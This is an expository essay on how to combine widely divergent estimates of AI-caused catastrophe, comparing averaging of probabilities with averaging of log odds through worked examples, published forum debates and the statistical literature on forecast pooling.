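# Divergent AI risk estimates: rival world models or evidence about one quantity

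## What is the dispute, and how much does it change the answer?

A doom estimate is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction, or a comparable catastrophe, by a given date. Researchers and forecasters have published many of these estimates, which vary unusually widely, from near zero to near certainty. Anyone who wants a single figure, for example to set a research budget or decide how strictly to regulate AI companies, has to combine them. The two common methods are to average the probabilities and to average their log odds, a rescaling that stretches out very small and very large probabilities. The two methods give nearly the same answer on most questions, but on AI risk their answers can differ by a factor of six, and in some cases by a factor of more than a hundred, even with the same estimates and weights.

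A doom estimate is a degree of belief. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but nobody has a set of civilizations that built advanced AI from which to count the survivors. Someone who says 20% means, roughly, that 4 to 1 against would be fair betting odds. Two people can say 20% and 0.1% without either having miscounted anything, and future events may not do much to settle their disagreement. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the higher estimate, but few people would survive to compare the two. If the deadline passes without a catastrophe, the evidence for the lower estimate will be weak, because the second person gave that outcome a probability of 99.9%, only about 1.25 times the first person's 80%.

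### The two averages

The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Going from 1% to 0.1% is about as big a step in log odds as going from 0.1% to 0.01%. In probability, the first step is 0.9 percentage points and the second is 0.09. Most of the practical difference between the two averages arises because the two scales treat small probabilities differently.

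Suppose $n$ people give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and each person gets a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. (With no reason to trust one person more than another, each weight is $1/n$.) The arithmetic pool, which statisticians also call the linear pool, is the weighted average of the probabilities:

$$P_{\text{arithmetic}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, p_i$$

The log-odds pool is the weighted average of the log odds, turned back into a probability:

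$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad P_{\text{log-odds}} = \frac{e^{L}}{1+e^{L}}$$

Averaging the logarithms of $n$ numbers and then undoing the logarithm gives their geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of their product. So the log-odds pool is the geometric mean of the odds, and it goes by that name in much of the literature.

The choice of pooling method hardly matters for middling probabilities. Estimates of 30% and 60% have an arithmetic pool of 45% and a log-odds pool of 44.5%. The choice starts to matter when one estimate is very small. When every estimate is below 50%, the log-odds pool is never higher than the arithmetic pool, because the curve that converts log odds back into probabilities bends upward throughout that range.

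### 20% against 0.12%

In the spring of 2023, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven skeptics to work through their disagreement over eight weeks. It published the study in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse so severe that world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

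Treat these two figures as the estimates of two camps, where a camp is a group of forecasters with similar doom estimates and similar reasons for them, and give the camps equal weight. The arithmetic pool is (20% + 0.12%)/2, or 10.1%. For the log-odds pool, the odds are 0.25 and 0.0012, their geometric mean is 0.0173, and turning that back into a probability gives 1.7%. (Pooling two medians is not the same as pooling all 22 forecasts, so neither number is the study's own combined forecast.)

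Changing one input at a time shows what drives each pool:

| Concerned camp | Skeptical camp | Arithmetic pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 0.00012% | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| 40% | 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

In the second row, the skeptics' estimate is a thousand times smaller, which barely changes the arithmetic pool but reduces the log-odds pool about thirtyfold. In the third row, their estimate is ten times larger, which adds half a percentage point to the arithmetic pool and triples the log-odds pool. In the last row, the concerned camp's estimate is doubled, which doubles the arithmetic pool and affects the log-odds pool less.

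So someone who uses the arithmetic pool needs to know how good the concerned camp's reasons are, but once the skeptics' number is small, its exact size matters little. Someone who uses the log-odds pool needs the skeptics' number to be right to within a factor of two or three, and it's doubtful that many people can tell by introspection even whether their degree of belief is 0.1% or 0.01%.

The gap can also be expressed in weights. An arithmetic pool of the same two estimates gives 1.7% only if the concerned camp gets a weight of 8% and the skeptics 92%. If the skeptics' estimate were 0.00012%, matching the log-odds pool would mean giving the concerned camp a weight of about 0.3%. The log-odds pool weights the two camps equally, but on the probability scale its result is what someone would believe if they were already fairly sure that the skeptics were right, and surer the more extreme the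 skeptics' number. This is reasonable if people give extreme numbers only when they have strong grounds for them, but it is a bad mistake if the extreme number comes from overconfidence.

Another source of confusion is taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves. The geometric mean of 20% and 0.12% is 1.55%, and that of the corresponding chances of *no* catastrophe, 80% and 99.88%, is 89.4%. These add up to 90.9%, but the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe must total 100%. Dividing each by their sum corrects this and raises the chance of catastrophe to 1.7%, exactly the result of pooling the log-odds. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher whose forum posts began much of this dispute, treated the two methods as different in *Aggregating forecasts* until a reader pointed out that they give the same result after this correction.

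### Two readings of the same numbers

Behind the choice of average is a question about what the estimates are.

On the rival-hypotheses reading, the estimates come from competing world models, one of which is roughly right. A world model here is a connected set of assumptions about AI and society from which a doom estimate follows. The risk is about 0.12% if the world works more or less as the skeptics think, and about 20% if it works as the concerned camp thinks. Someone who gives each model an even chance should put the risk at 10.1%.

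On the noisy-signal reading, every estimate is the same underlying value plus some error, and neither camp's estimate is right as it stands. The underlying value has to be something like the probability that an ideally careful person would reach from the available evidence. If people's errors are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten, averaging the log odds tends to cancel the errors, and the best guess is somewhere near 1.7%.

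Nobody can tell which reading applies from the numbers alone, because it depends on where they came from. Two examples in the comments under Alex Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021) use the same ten estimates of an event's chance. Nine people say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10, so the arithmetic pool is about 1 in 100 and the log-odds pool about 1 in 20 million. In the first example, the event is winning a lottery with randomly picked numbers. The tenth person is wrong, and anyone who trusts the arithmetic pool will waste money on tickets. In the second, the event is catching, within a year, a virus whose genome contains a certain sequence. The nine worked out how rarely a sequence of that length would turn up by chance, while the tenth looked it up in a database and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Here the log-odds pool is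 too low by a factor of about two million, and even the arithmetic pool is ten times too low.

### The exchange of 2021

The dispute in its present form began in autumn 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, websites where many people who think about AI risk also argue about forecasting. On 3 September, Sevilla recommended the log-odds pool as the default for combining forecasts in general, citing its record on past questions and its good behavior when forecasters receive new evidence.

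Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, objected that this was wrong for the many decisions that depend on the probability multiplied by the stakes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher in the same circles, agreed with the default, though he is sometimes grouped with the critics. He made an exception for cases where only one of the estimates is correct and nobody knows which, because the arithmetic pool is then exactly right.

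Sevilla accepted the exception in his follow-up, *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021). He kept the log-odds pool as the default, but only for all-considered estimates, in which the forecaster has already allowed for being wrong about the underlying world model. For models with mutually exclusive assumptions, he recommended the arithmetic pool. His example was a set of dates for transformative AI, one assuming that it will grow out of today's kind of language model and another assuming that it will come from emulated brains. He also thought that the weights given to different forecasters mattered much more in practice than the choice of average.

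Mennen's post, online by mid-November, reverses the defaults. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, averaging their log odds gives 3.2%, which Mennen called a bad answer, preferring the plain average of 5.5%. The main argument for the plain average was the case Cotton-Barratt had singled out, in which one source is roughly right and nobody knows which. Mennen granted that sometimes neither average is any good, for instance when two experts have independent evidence pointing the same way. In the post, Mennen called averaging log odds "senseless", but retracted that in later comments under the username AlexMennen because the method had apparently done well on real forecasting questions.

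By the end, the two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Both would average probabilities across rival models when one of the models is right. They still disagreed about what to do by default, when nobody has said where the numbers come from. Doom estimates are a hard case because people seldom say whether their figure is the output of one world model or already includes their doubts about that model.

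### An early case in AI risk

About a year later, the choice of average determined the main result of an essay about AI risk. The Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, was running a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk. Its central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people about six steps that would all have to happen for an out-of-control AGI to disempower humanity. Their direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%. Bates combined their answers on the six steps in a simulation, summarized the result with the geometric mean of the odds, and reported a best estimate of about 1.6%.

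The averaging accounts for only part of that drop, since the simulation also changed how the steps fit together. But one critic, who wanted the headline figure to be the mean of the probabilities, put that mean at 9.7%, six times higher. The funder had given 3% as an example of a figure low enough to make it change direction, and had treated anything between 7% and 35% as less than a major revision. The choice of average therefore determined whether the essay's estimate was low enough to justify a change of strategy.

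The log odds of 0% are minus infinity, so a single answer of 0% in the survey would pull the whole log-odds pool down to zero. Bates therefore changed every answer of 0% to 1% and every answer of 100% to 99% before converting to odds. This made a respondent who wrote 99.9% appear more certain in the data than one who wrote 100%. Bates judged that this would not materially affect the results. The arithmetic pool would not have required changing any answers.

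## When is it right to average the probabilities?

Anyone who treats the models as rival hypotheses has to average their probabilities, because the average follows from the basic rules of probability.

Call the models $M_1, \dots, M_n$. If exactly one of them is true, then either doom happens and $M_1$ is true, or doom happens and $M_2$ is true, and so on down the list. These possibilities exclude one another, so their probabilities add up:

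$$P(\text{doom}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{doom and } M_i)$$

The chance that $M_i$ is true and doom happens is the chance that $M_i$ is true, multiplied by the chance of doom if it is. Writing $w_i$ for the chance that $M_i$ is true gives

$$P(\text{doom}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \times P(\text{doom} \mid M_i)$$

This is the law of total probability, and it has the same form as the arithmetic pool. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely ways the world might be. The skeptics' model holds in 5,000 of them, and 0.12% of those, or 6, end in catastrophe. The concerned camp's model holds in the other 5,000, and 20% of those, or 1,000, end in catastrophe. The total is 1,006 out of 10,000, or 10.1%.

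The models have to exclude one another, because otherwise the sum counts some catastrophes twice. "AI progress will be slow" and "advanced AI will be hard to control" can't be separate entries on the list, since both may be true. One of the models also has to be right, or near enough that its estimate is about what the true model would give. And each weight has to be the probability that its model is the right one, which is a different thing from how clever or how numerous its supporters are. (The estimates must also be what each model implies by itself, before its supporters have made any allowance for being wrong.)

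Cotton-Barratt made his 2021 exception for this case. He contrasted it with what he took to be the usual situation, where every estimate is some evidence about the answer. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes the same case in terms of experts. One expert has used all the available information and is well calibrated, meaning that things to which the expert gives 20% happen 20% of the time. The others add nothing, and you can't tell which expert is the good one even after seeing everyone's estimates. The last condition fails if an estimate is so extreme that it changes how much you trust its author, and you should then adjust the weights before averaging.

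### Surveyors and coins

In the same exchange, Ord gave the example of a rented house. One surveyor puts the chance that it collapses on any given night at 50%, and another at 0.00000000001%. Averaging the probabilities gives 25%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 1 in 3 million. Ord thought you shouldn't sleep there tonight.

One commenter objected that both figures were absurd for a house on a rental site, and that 25% was absurd too. Another thought that a competent forecaster would almost never give a number like 0.00000000001% without very good grounds. Ord replied that scientists often do this when they model a situation, calculate a chance of one in a trillion, and report it without allowing for a mistake in the model. The commenters are right that a guest who knows how rarely rented houses collapse should distrust the surveyor who says 50%, but the guest can still average the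 probabilities and give that surveyor less weight. To reach 1 in 3 million this way, the guest would have to put the chance that this surveyor is right at about 1 in 1.6 million.

Ord was more broadly concerned with decisions. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain and another is worth 500 if some event happens, and two experts put the chance of the event at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 if you average the probabilities, which is better than the certain 10, but only about 5 if you pool the log odds. If each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, gambles like this are worth about 25 on average.

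The 25% for the house applies only to tonight. If the alarmed surveyor is right, the house will last about two nights, and if the other is right, about ten trillion, so the average is about five trillion nights. Treating 25% as a fixed nightly rate would give four. The same mistake is easy to make with doom estimates, so each model's cumulative risk up to the date in question has to be calculated before averaging. Suppose two models put the *yearly* risk at 1% and 0.01%. Over 75 years, the risks are 52.9% and 0.7%, which average 26.8%. Averaging the yearly figures first gives a 75-year risk of 31.6%, which is too high.

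The critic who wanted Bates's essay to report the mean of the probabilities gave an example with coins. A fair coin flip decides which of two biased coins to flip next, one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that does so 1% of the time. Before the first flip, the chance that the second flip lands heads is 50%, which is the arithmetic mean of 99% and 1%. Their geometric mean is about 10%.

This example refutes only the geometric mean of the probabilities before it is rescaled so that heads and tails total 100%. The odds of heads are 99 for one coin and 1/99 for the other, so their geometric mean is 1, and the log-odds pool also gives 50%. Bates had averaged the odds, though the essay's wording left that unclear.

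The two pools give different answers in an asymmetric version, where the fair coin chooses between a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 0.12% of the time. Ten thousand rounds will produce about 1,006 heads, which matches the arithmetic pool, while the log-odds pool implies about 170. The critic later proposed a lopsided game too, in which the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The player wins 25% of the time and gains an average of $5 a game, but the log-odds pool is 9%, which implies an average loss of $11 a game.

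The critic also described a single 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball in three ways, each of which starts with a random choice between two urns. The arithmetic pool is the same for all three, but the log-odds pool isn't:

| Choice between urns | Arithmetic pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of an urn with 9.9% dangerous balls or one with 10.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Even chance of an urn with 19% or one with 1% | 10% | 4.6% |
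| 10% chance of an urn with 99.1%, 90% chance of one with 0.1% | 10% | 0.3% |

The person drawing the ball faces the same danger each time. The log-odds pool falls only because more of the uncertainty is about which urn they are drawing from.

A similar problem arises when people divide the risk of doom by cause. Suppose the concerned camp's 20% consists of 19% for AI seizing power and 1% for people misusing it, while the skeptics' 0.12% consists of 0.01% and 0.11%. Averaging the log-odds for each cause gives probabilities of 0.48% and 0.33%, which add up to 0.8%, but averaging the log-odds of the totals gives 1.7%. Averaging the probabilities gives 10.1% either way. Mennen's post makes this argument with three experts and three possible outcomes. A commenter suggested rescaling the pooled figures so that they add up properly, but Mennen answered that the estimate for one outcome would then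 depend on which other outcomes people had asked about.

The coin games don't settle what to do with a survey, because one of the biases in them is the real one by construction, whereas Bates had 42 people's opinions. Another commenter thought these opinions were closer to forecasts by equally informed people than to rival worlds. Bates saw no principled reason to insist on either average. The critic would pool log odds when several experts estimate the same input, but would average probabilities once a person has a spread of possible risks and has to act on it. Both averages can therefore have a place in one calculation. This fits the view of the philosophers Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), that there is "no one pooling strategy that works for every occasion".

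### Where do the weights come from?

When one camp's estimate is tiny, the weighted arithmetic mean is roughly the other camp's estimate multiplied by its weight. If the concerned camp's estimate is 20%, the mean is 1.1% when that camp gets a weight of 5%, 5.1% when it gets 25%, and 15% when it gets 75%. Two people can therefore agree to average the probabilities, agree on what each camp's model implies, and still get results that differ more than tenfold, because averaging turns most of the original disagreement about AI into a disagreement about the weights.

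The number of people in each camp is a poor basis for weighting their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's study had eleven people on each side because the institute set it up that way. If it had recruited twenty concerned participants and two skeptics with the same views, weighting by headcount would give 18.2%. With two concerned participants and twenty skeptics, it would give 1.9%, though nobody would have learned anything more about AI. People who already think AI may kill everyone are also more likely to work on AI risk and to answer surveys about it. And the members of a camp have mostly read the same arguments, so if those arguments contain a mistake, any additional member has probably made it too.

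In the lottery and virus examples, each person got a weight of one tenth. The tenth person's weight should have been the probability that they were right, which was almost zero for the lottery and almost one for the virus. With those weights, averaging the probabilities gives a sensible answer in both cases.

Weighting each model equally, instead of each person, doesn't solve the problem, because the average then depends on how the models are divided. Splitting the concerned camp's model into two, one about AI systems with bad goals and one about careless developers, while keeping the skeptics' as one, raises the concerned camp's weight from a half to two thirds and the pooled estimate from 10.1% to 13.4%.

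Statisticians have a formal method for weighting models, called Bayesian model averaging. They give each model a prior weight, multiply it by the probability the model gave to the data later observed, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. But Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, point out that these weights can be very sensitive to choices that hardly affect a model's predictions. In their example, a model has one unknown number, which probably lies between −1 and 1. Before seeing the data, a statistician might assume that the number is within about 10 of zero, or within about 100. Both assumptions lead to practically the same estimate, but the vaguer one makes the model's posterior probability about ten times lower. If this tenfold drop happened to the concerned camp's model, starting from equal weights, its weight would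 fall to about 9% and the pooled estimate to 1.9%.

World models of AI are much vaguer than anything in that paper. Few of their supporters have written down how probable each observation so far should have been under their model. New evidence can still change the weights, but someone has to choose the starting weights, and for now they must do so mostly by judgment.

### What if every model is wrong?

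Bayesian model averaging, as Yao and colleagues explain, suits cases where one of the models being averaged is true, but neither camp's account of AI seems likely to be true as it stands. If none of the models is true, then as data accumulate nearly all the weight goes to the one closest to the truth, even if it is still far off.

They recommend a method called stacking. It still averages the models' probabilities, but it chooses the weights by how well the *average* predicts. Each of the $n$ observations $y_i$ takes a turn at being left out, every model makes a prediction for it from the rest of the data, $y_{-i}$, and the weights are the ones that maximize

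$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k} w_k \, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$$

A stacking weight measures how useful a model is in the mixture, not the probability that the model is true, so it makes sense even if every model is false. But stacking sets the weights by how well the models predict held-out outcomes, and there are none for human extinction. Stacking the two camps' forecasts would require scoring them on other questions, such as how fast AI systems improve, and hoping that forecasters who are accurate on those questions are also accurate about extinction.

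Averaging probabilities may also be the wrong way to combine models that are all wrong. In *Locking and Quacking*, Yao, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) tried log-linear pooling, which raises each model's distribution to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together and rescales the product. For a yes-or-no event, this is the log-odds pool. They simulated data and fitted two models, one that assumed a variance of exactly 1 and one that assumed a mean of exactly 0. In one of four scenarios, the true mean was 4 and the true variance was 3, so both models were wrong. The log-linear pool was among the best methods in that scenario and in the other three.

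With plenty of data, the model that assumes a variance of 1 gives a narrow bell curve around 4, and the model that assumes a mean of 0 gives a very wide one around 0. A log-linear pool with about 30% of the weight on the narrow curve gives a single bell curve with a mean of 3.6 and a variance of 3, which is close to the true distribution. An ordinary average of the two curves gives a narrow hump on top of a wide one.

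This advantage doesn't carry over to doom estimates, because it lies in the shape of the combined curve, and a yes-or-no event has a single probability rather than a curve. With suitable weights, either pool can produce any figure between 0.12% and 20%, but none outside that range. Yao and colleagues also fitted their weights to 200 data points, using a scoring method that works only for continuous outcomes.

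A simpler fix is to add "none of these" to the list. If each camp gets a weight of 40% and accounts that nobody has thought of get the remaining 20%, the two camps contribute 8 percentage points to the pooled estimate. The unknown accounts add between 0 and 20 points, depending on the risk assigned to them. A 5% risk under "none of these" gives a pooled estimate of 9%, and a 50% risk gives 18%. These numbers are guesses, but stating them shows how much the pooled estimate depends on guesswork.

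The truth may also lie between the camps. Yao and colleagues would ideally build a larger model that contains the separate ones as special cases. Suppose the risk could be anything from 0.12% to 20%, with every value of the log odds in that range equally likely. The law of total probability still applies, with an integral in place of the sum, and it gives 4.2%. The same method of averaging gives 10.1% if we assume that one of two quite different accounts must be right. People who like the idea of rival models but find 10.1% too high may really be objecting to that assumption.

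### Are averages too cautious?

A mathematical result also seems to count against averaging probabilities altogether. Suppose a type of event happens half the time, and two perfectly calibrated forecasters with independent clues each say either 80% or 20%. When both say 80%, their clues together justify 94%, but the average is still 80%. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved more generally that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough, meaning that it stays too far from 0% and 100%. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) adds that the loss of sharpness grows as the forecasts diverge. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that, on that paper's measure, the average is underconfident by twice the expected disagreement among the forecasts. With camps as far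 apart as 20% and 0.12%, the underconfidence could be large.

But the result holds only if every forecaster is calibrated, and under the rival-hypotheses reading they aren't. In the game with the 20% coin and the 0.12% coin, heads comes up 10.1% of the time, so someone who always says 20% and someone who always says 0.12% are both badly calibrated, but the average of their forecasts is calibrated.

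Even if both camps were calibrated, it wouldn't follow that 10.1% is too high. The usual correction moves a pooled forecast away from the frequency of such events. In the 80% example, the frequency is 50%, so the correction moves the forecast above 80%. Nobody knows the frequency of AI catastrophes, so we can't tell whether the correction should raise or lower the forecast.

Averaging can be useful in practice because it produces a more cautious forecast. Gneiting and Ranjan showed in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) that averaging tends to widen the combined forecast, and they think this helps explain why it has done well when the individual forecasts were too narrow. They note that real forecasts are "hardly ever ideal". A better correction would be to fit a curve that turns pooled forecasts into calibrated ones, as Ranjan and Gneiting proposed, but this requires a record of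 past forecasts and outcomes.

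## When is it right to average the log odds?

Averaging the log odds fits the noisy-signal reading, in which all the estimates are attempts at the same number. For estimates of AI catastrophe, it isn't obvious what that number is. AI will either cause a catastrophe by 2100 or it won't, so if people were trying to guess the outcome, the right answer would be 0% or 100%, and 20% and 0.12% would both be wrong.

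### What could everyone be estimating?

One candidate is an objective chance, meaning a probability that belongs to the world, like a coin's bias. If the present state of the world fixes a 3% chance of catastrophe, forecasters' estimates can be more or less accurate. But much of what they disagree about, such as how hard it is to control a very capable AI system, probably already has an answer that nobody knows, and so isn't a matter of chance.

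The better candidate is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from the available evidence. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) defines this target fairly exactly as the probability that would lead to the best decisions on average, given all the information that any of the forecasters could have. The target can be 3% even if the outcome is already settled, because some uncertainty remains after all the available information is used.

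Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, find the whole picture rather implausible. Even if there is a true probability, they doubt that forecasters see it with independent noise, because the forecasters would all have to apply the same procedures to the same data and differ only by "making numerous small mistakes". That description poorly fits people who disagree about whether AI systems will have goals of their own.

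They also point out that the noise could be on any of several scales. Forecasters might see the true probability plus an error, or its log odds plus an error, and the appropriate average is different in each case. So treating forecasts as noisy signals justifies averaging the log odds only under particular assumptions about the errors.

Averaging probabilities can work better than averaging log odds even when two people have noisy evidence about one true quantity, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose both start with every possible bias equally likely, and each watches a separate set of 100 tosses. One sees 20 heads and the other sees none. By Bayes' rule, the first should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 21/102, or 20.6%, and the second at 1/102, or 1.0%. Someone who had seen all 200 tosses would say 21/202, or 10.4%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 10.8%, while averaging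 their log odds gives 4.8%.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove in *Geometric Pooling* that, in such cases, geometrically combining the two people's full distributions over the coin's bias gives a probability of heads on the next toss that is exactly the arithmetic average of their two predictions. This requires samples of equal size and a starting distribution from a standard family that includes the uniform one. So even someone who favors geometric pooling can end up averaging the forecasts of the event arithmetically.

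### Why the errors might multiply

The log-odds pool needs errors that add up on the log-odds scale. If $p^*$ is the ideal reasoner's probability and $p_i$ is what forecaster $i$ reports, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} + \varepsilon_i$$

where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent of one another and average zero. An error that adds to the log odds multiplies the odds.

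Bayes' rule gives one reason to average log odds. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. It therefore adds the log of that ratio to the log odds. A commenter under *Average probabilities, not log odds* used this to answer Mennen's claim that averaging log odds is never correct. Suppose all the forecasters start from the same odds and see the same good evidence, but each also falls for some fake evidence, and each fake piece is equally likely to favor the claim or count against it. If each fake piece doubles or halves the odds, eleven of them produce an error with a standard deviation of about 3.3 doublings, or a factor of ten in the odds.

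People also often reach small probabilities by multiplying. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2021) describes a model that treats the chance of a disaster causing extinction as a product of conditional probabilities, beginning with the chance that the disaster originates and the chance that it then scales up. Bates's essay multiplied the probabilities of six steps. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of 2.6, and the six errors are independent, the product will typically be off by a factor of ten. This is only approximate, because nobody can overestimate a step by a factor of 2.6 if its true probability is 80%.

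Forecasters also make random errors when they turn a feeling of confidence into a number. Near the ends of the probability scale, these errors can't be symmetric. If the best estimate is 1%, a forecaster can be too low by at most one percentage point but too high by up to 99. Baron and colleagues assume that the errors are symmetric in log odds. They acknowledge that the errors might lean one way, in particular cases or in general, but say they have no reason to think so, and they list the assumption among the things future research should test. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) also builds its pooling formula on the log-odds scale.

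They also estimated the size of the noise, using 80 questions about world politics from a study with almost 2,000 volunteers. In natural log odds, the standard deviation was about 2.5 for people who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question and 3.0 for the rest, or factors of about 12 and 20 in the odds. This is the noise in people's private reading of the evidence. In the model, people then tone down their answers because they know they are missing information, which would reduce the noise in the numbers they report to a factor of about four. Questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by January 2012 are much easier than AI risk, so a factor of ten for doom estimates doesn't seem excessive.

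With errors of that size, the arithmetic pool does badly. Say the ideal probability is one in a million, and three people report ten in a million, one in a million and one in ten million. The log-odds pool is exactly right, and the arithmetic pool is 3.7 times too high. If the errors follow a bell curve in log odds with a standard deviation $\sigma$, the arithmetic mean of very many small probabilities is too high by a factor of

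$$e^{\sigma^2/2} = e^{(\ln 10)^2/2} \approx 14$$

when $\sigma$ is one order of magnitude. Half of the inflated average comes from the roughly one forecaster in a hundred who is too high by a factor of 200 or more. A panel of ten will usually not include such a person, so its arithmetic pool will usually overshoot by less. The factor also shrinks as the true risk rises, because nobody can report more than 100%. By my arithmetic it is about 10 for a true risk of 0.1%, and about 5 for a true risk of 1.7%.

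The median would also work here. If half the errors are upward and half downward, the middle forecast is a fair estimate on any scale, and one extreme answer can't move it far. But with eleven people near 20% and eleven near 0.12%, the median falls in the gap between the two groups, and adding one person to either group moves the median into that group's range.

### Turning the average back into a probability

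The commenter offered the fake-evidence example as a case where averaging log odds is correct. A reply showed that it is not exactly correct there, even with only one forecaster.

The log-odds pool of one estimate is that estimate. Suppose a forecaster says 1.7%, you know their errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and you have no other information about the risk. The ideal reasoner's log odds are then as likely to be above the reported value as below it. But if the forecaster's odds are ten times too high, the ideal reasoner's probability is 0.17%, and if they are ten times too low, it is 14.8%. The average of those two is 7.5%, and averaging over every possible error gives 8.2%. You don't know the ideal reasoner's probability, so its possible values are rival hypotheses, and the law of total probability applies to them as it did to the camps' world models.

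More forecasters help, because the error in the average of $n$ independent log odds has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The correction then gets smaller:

| Independent estimates with a log-odds pool of 1.7% | Expected probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 1.7% |

The commenter retracted the claim, but noted that with enough forecasters the log-odds pool would still converge on the right answer and the arithmetic pool wouldn't. That is correct if the forecasters' errors are independent, but members of a camp share many of their errors, so 22 forecasters in two camps may provide little more information than two independent estimates.

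If there are only two estimates, 20% and 0.12%, the typical error is also probably larger than one order of magnitude. Their odds differ by a factor of about 200, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. Two independent readings that far apart suggest a standard deviation of about 1.6 orders, and errors of that size give an expected probability of 10.3%. This is close to the arithmetic pool of 10.1% only by coincidence, and two numbers are a very poor basis for estimating a standard deviation. Still, someone can fully accept the noisy-signal reading and get an answer far from 1.7%.

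These figures assume that you had no view about the risk before hearing the forecasts, but according to the reply, the right correction depends on what you thought beforehand. If you would have guessed 0.1%, give or take an order of magnitude, and then heard one equally noisy forecaster say 1.7%, your new estimate should be about 1.4%, slightly below the forecast. With no prior view, the correction lowers probabilities above 50% instead of raising them.

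Equal weights are another assumption. *Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates* draws on the idea that people's judgments center on a common truth and that each person's expertise determines how precise their judgments are. In that case, the best weight for each person is inversely proportional to the square of their typical error. If the skeptics' errors are twice as large as the concerned camp's in log odds, the skeptics get a weight of one fifth and the log-odds pool rises from 1.7% to 7.9%. If the concerned camp's errors are twice as large, the pool falls to 0.35%. I don't know of a good way to decide between these two cases, though it seems easier for an estimate of 0.12% to be wrong by a factor of ten than for an estimate of 20%.

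### Forecasters who look at different times

Another commenter in the same discussion found a case where averaging log odds works best for a different reason, and wrote a simulation of it. The probability of an event starts at 50% and moves around randomly as news arrives. At the end, the event happens with whatever probability has been reached. Each forecaster looks at the current probability once, at a random moment, and reports it. Nobody knows who looked early and who looked late.

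In symbols, the log odds $Y$ change according to

$$dY = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{e^{Y}-1}{e^{Y}+1}\,dt + \sigma\,dz$$

where $dz$ is a random step and $\sigma$ now stands for how fast the news moves. The first term pushes the log odds gently away from zero. It has to be there because a well-calibrated probability can't drift in a predictable direction. (If you expect your probability to be lower tomorrow, you should lower it today.) Without the push, a probability of 90% would tend to fall back toward 50%, and anyone who reported 90% would be overconfident. A comment under *Is Metaculus slow to update*, a post about a forecasting website, derives the same fact: calibrated probabilities don't drift, but their log odds do.

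A critic thought that the log odds moved randomly in the simulation, when it was actually the probability, and so objected that the simulation's forecasters were overconfident. The critic withdrew the objection after the commenter explained the setup.

The log-odds pool beat the arithmetic pool in a wide range of settings, and by more when the news moved faster. The best policy would be to copy whoever looked last, since that person knows everything the others know. You can't tell who that is, but the probability has had more time to move away from 50% when later forecasters look, so more extreme forecasts tend to be better informed. Suppose one forecaster looked at the start and says 50%, and another looked near the end and says 90%. The right answer is 90%. The arithmetic pool gives 70% and the log-odds pool gives 75%, which is slightly closer.

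All of this depends on the starting probability. If everyone starts at 0.12% instead of 50%, the person who still says 0.12% may have seen no evidence, while the person who says 20% has seen some. In that case, the right answer is 20%, and the arithmetic mean of the two estimates (10.1%) is much closer to it than the log-odds average (1.7%).

Mennen gives an example of this kind with 20 coin flips. One expert assigns every possible sequence of heads and tails the same probability, about one in a million. The other assigns 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert, whose number is less extreme, is the one claiming to know something remarkable about the coin. Averaging the log odds for that sequence yields 0.03%, which gives that claim little weight, while averaging the probabilities yields 5%.

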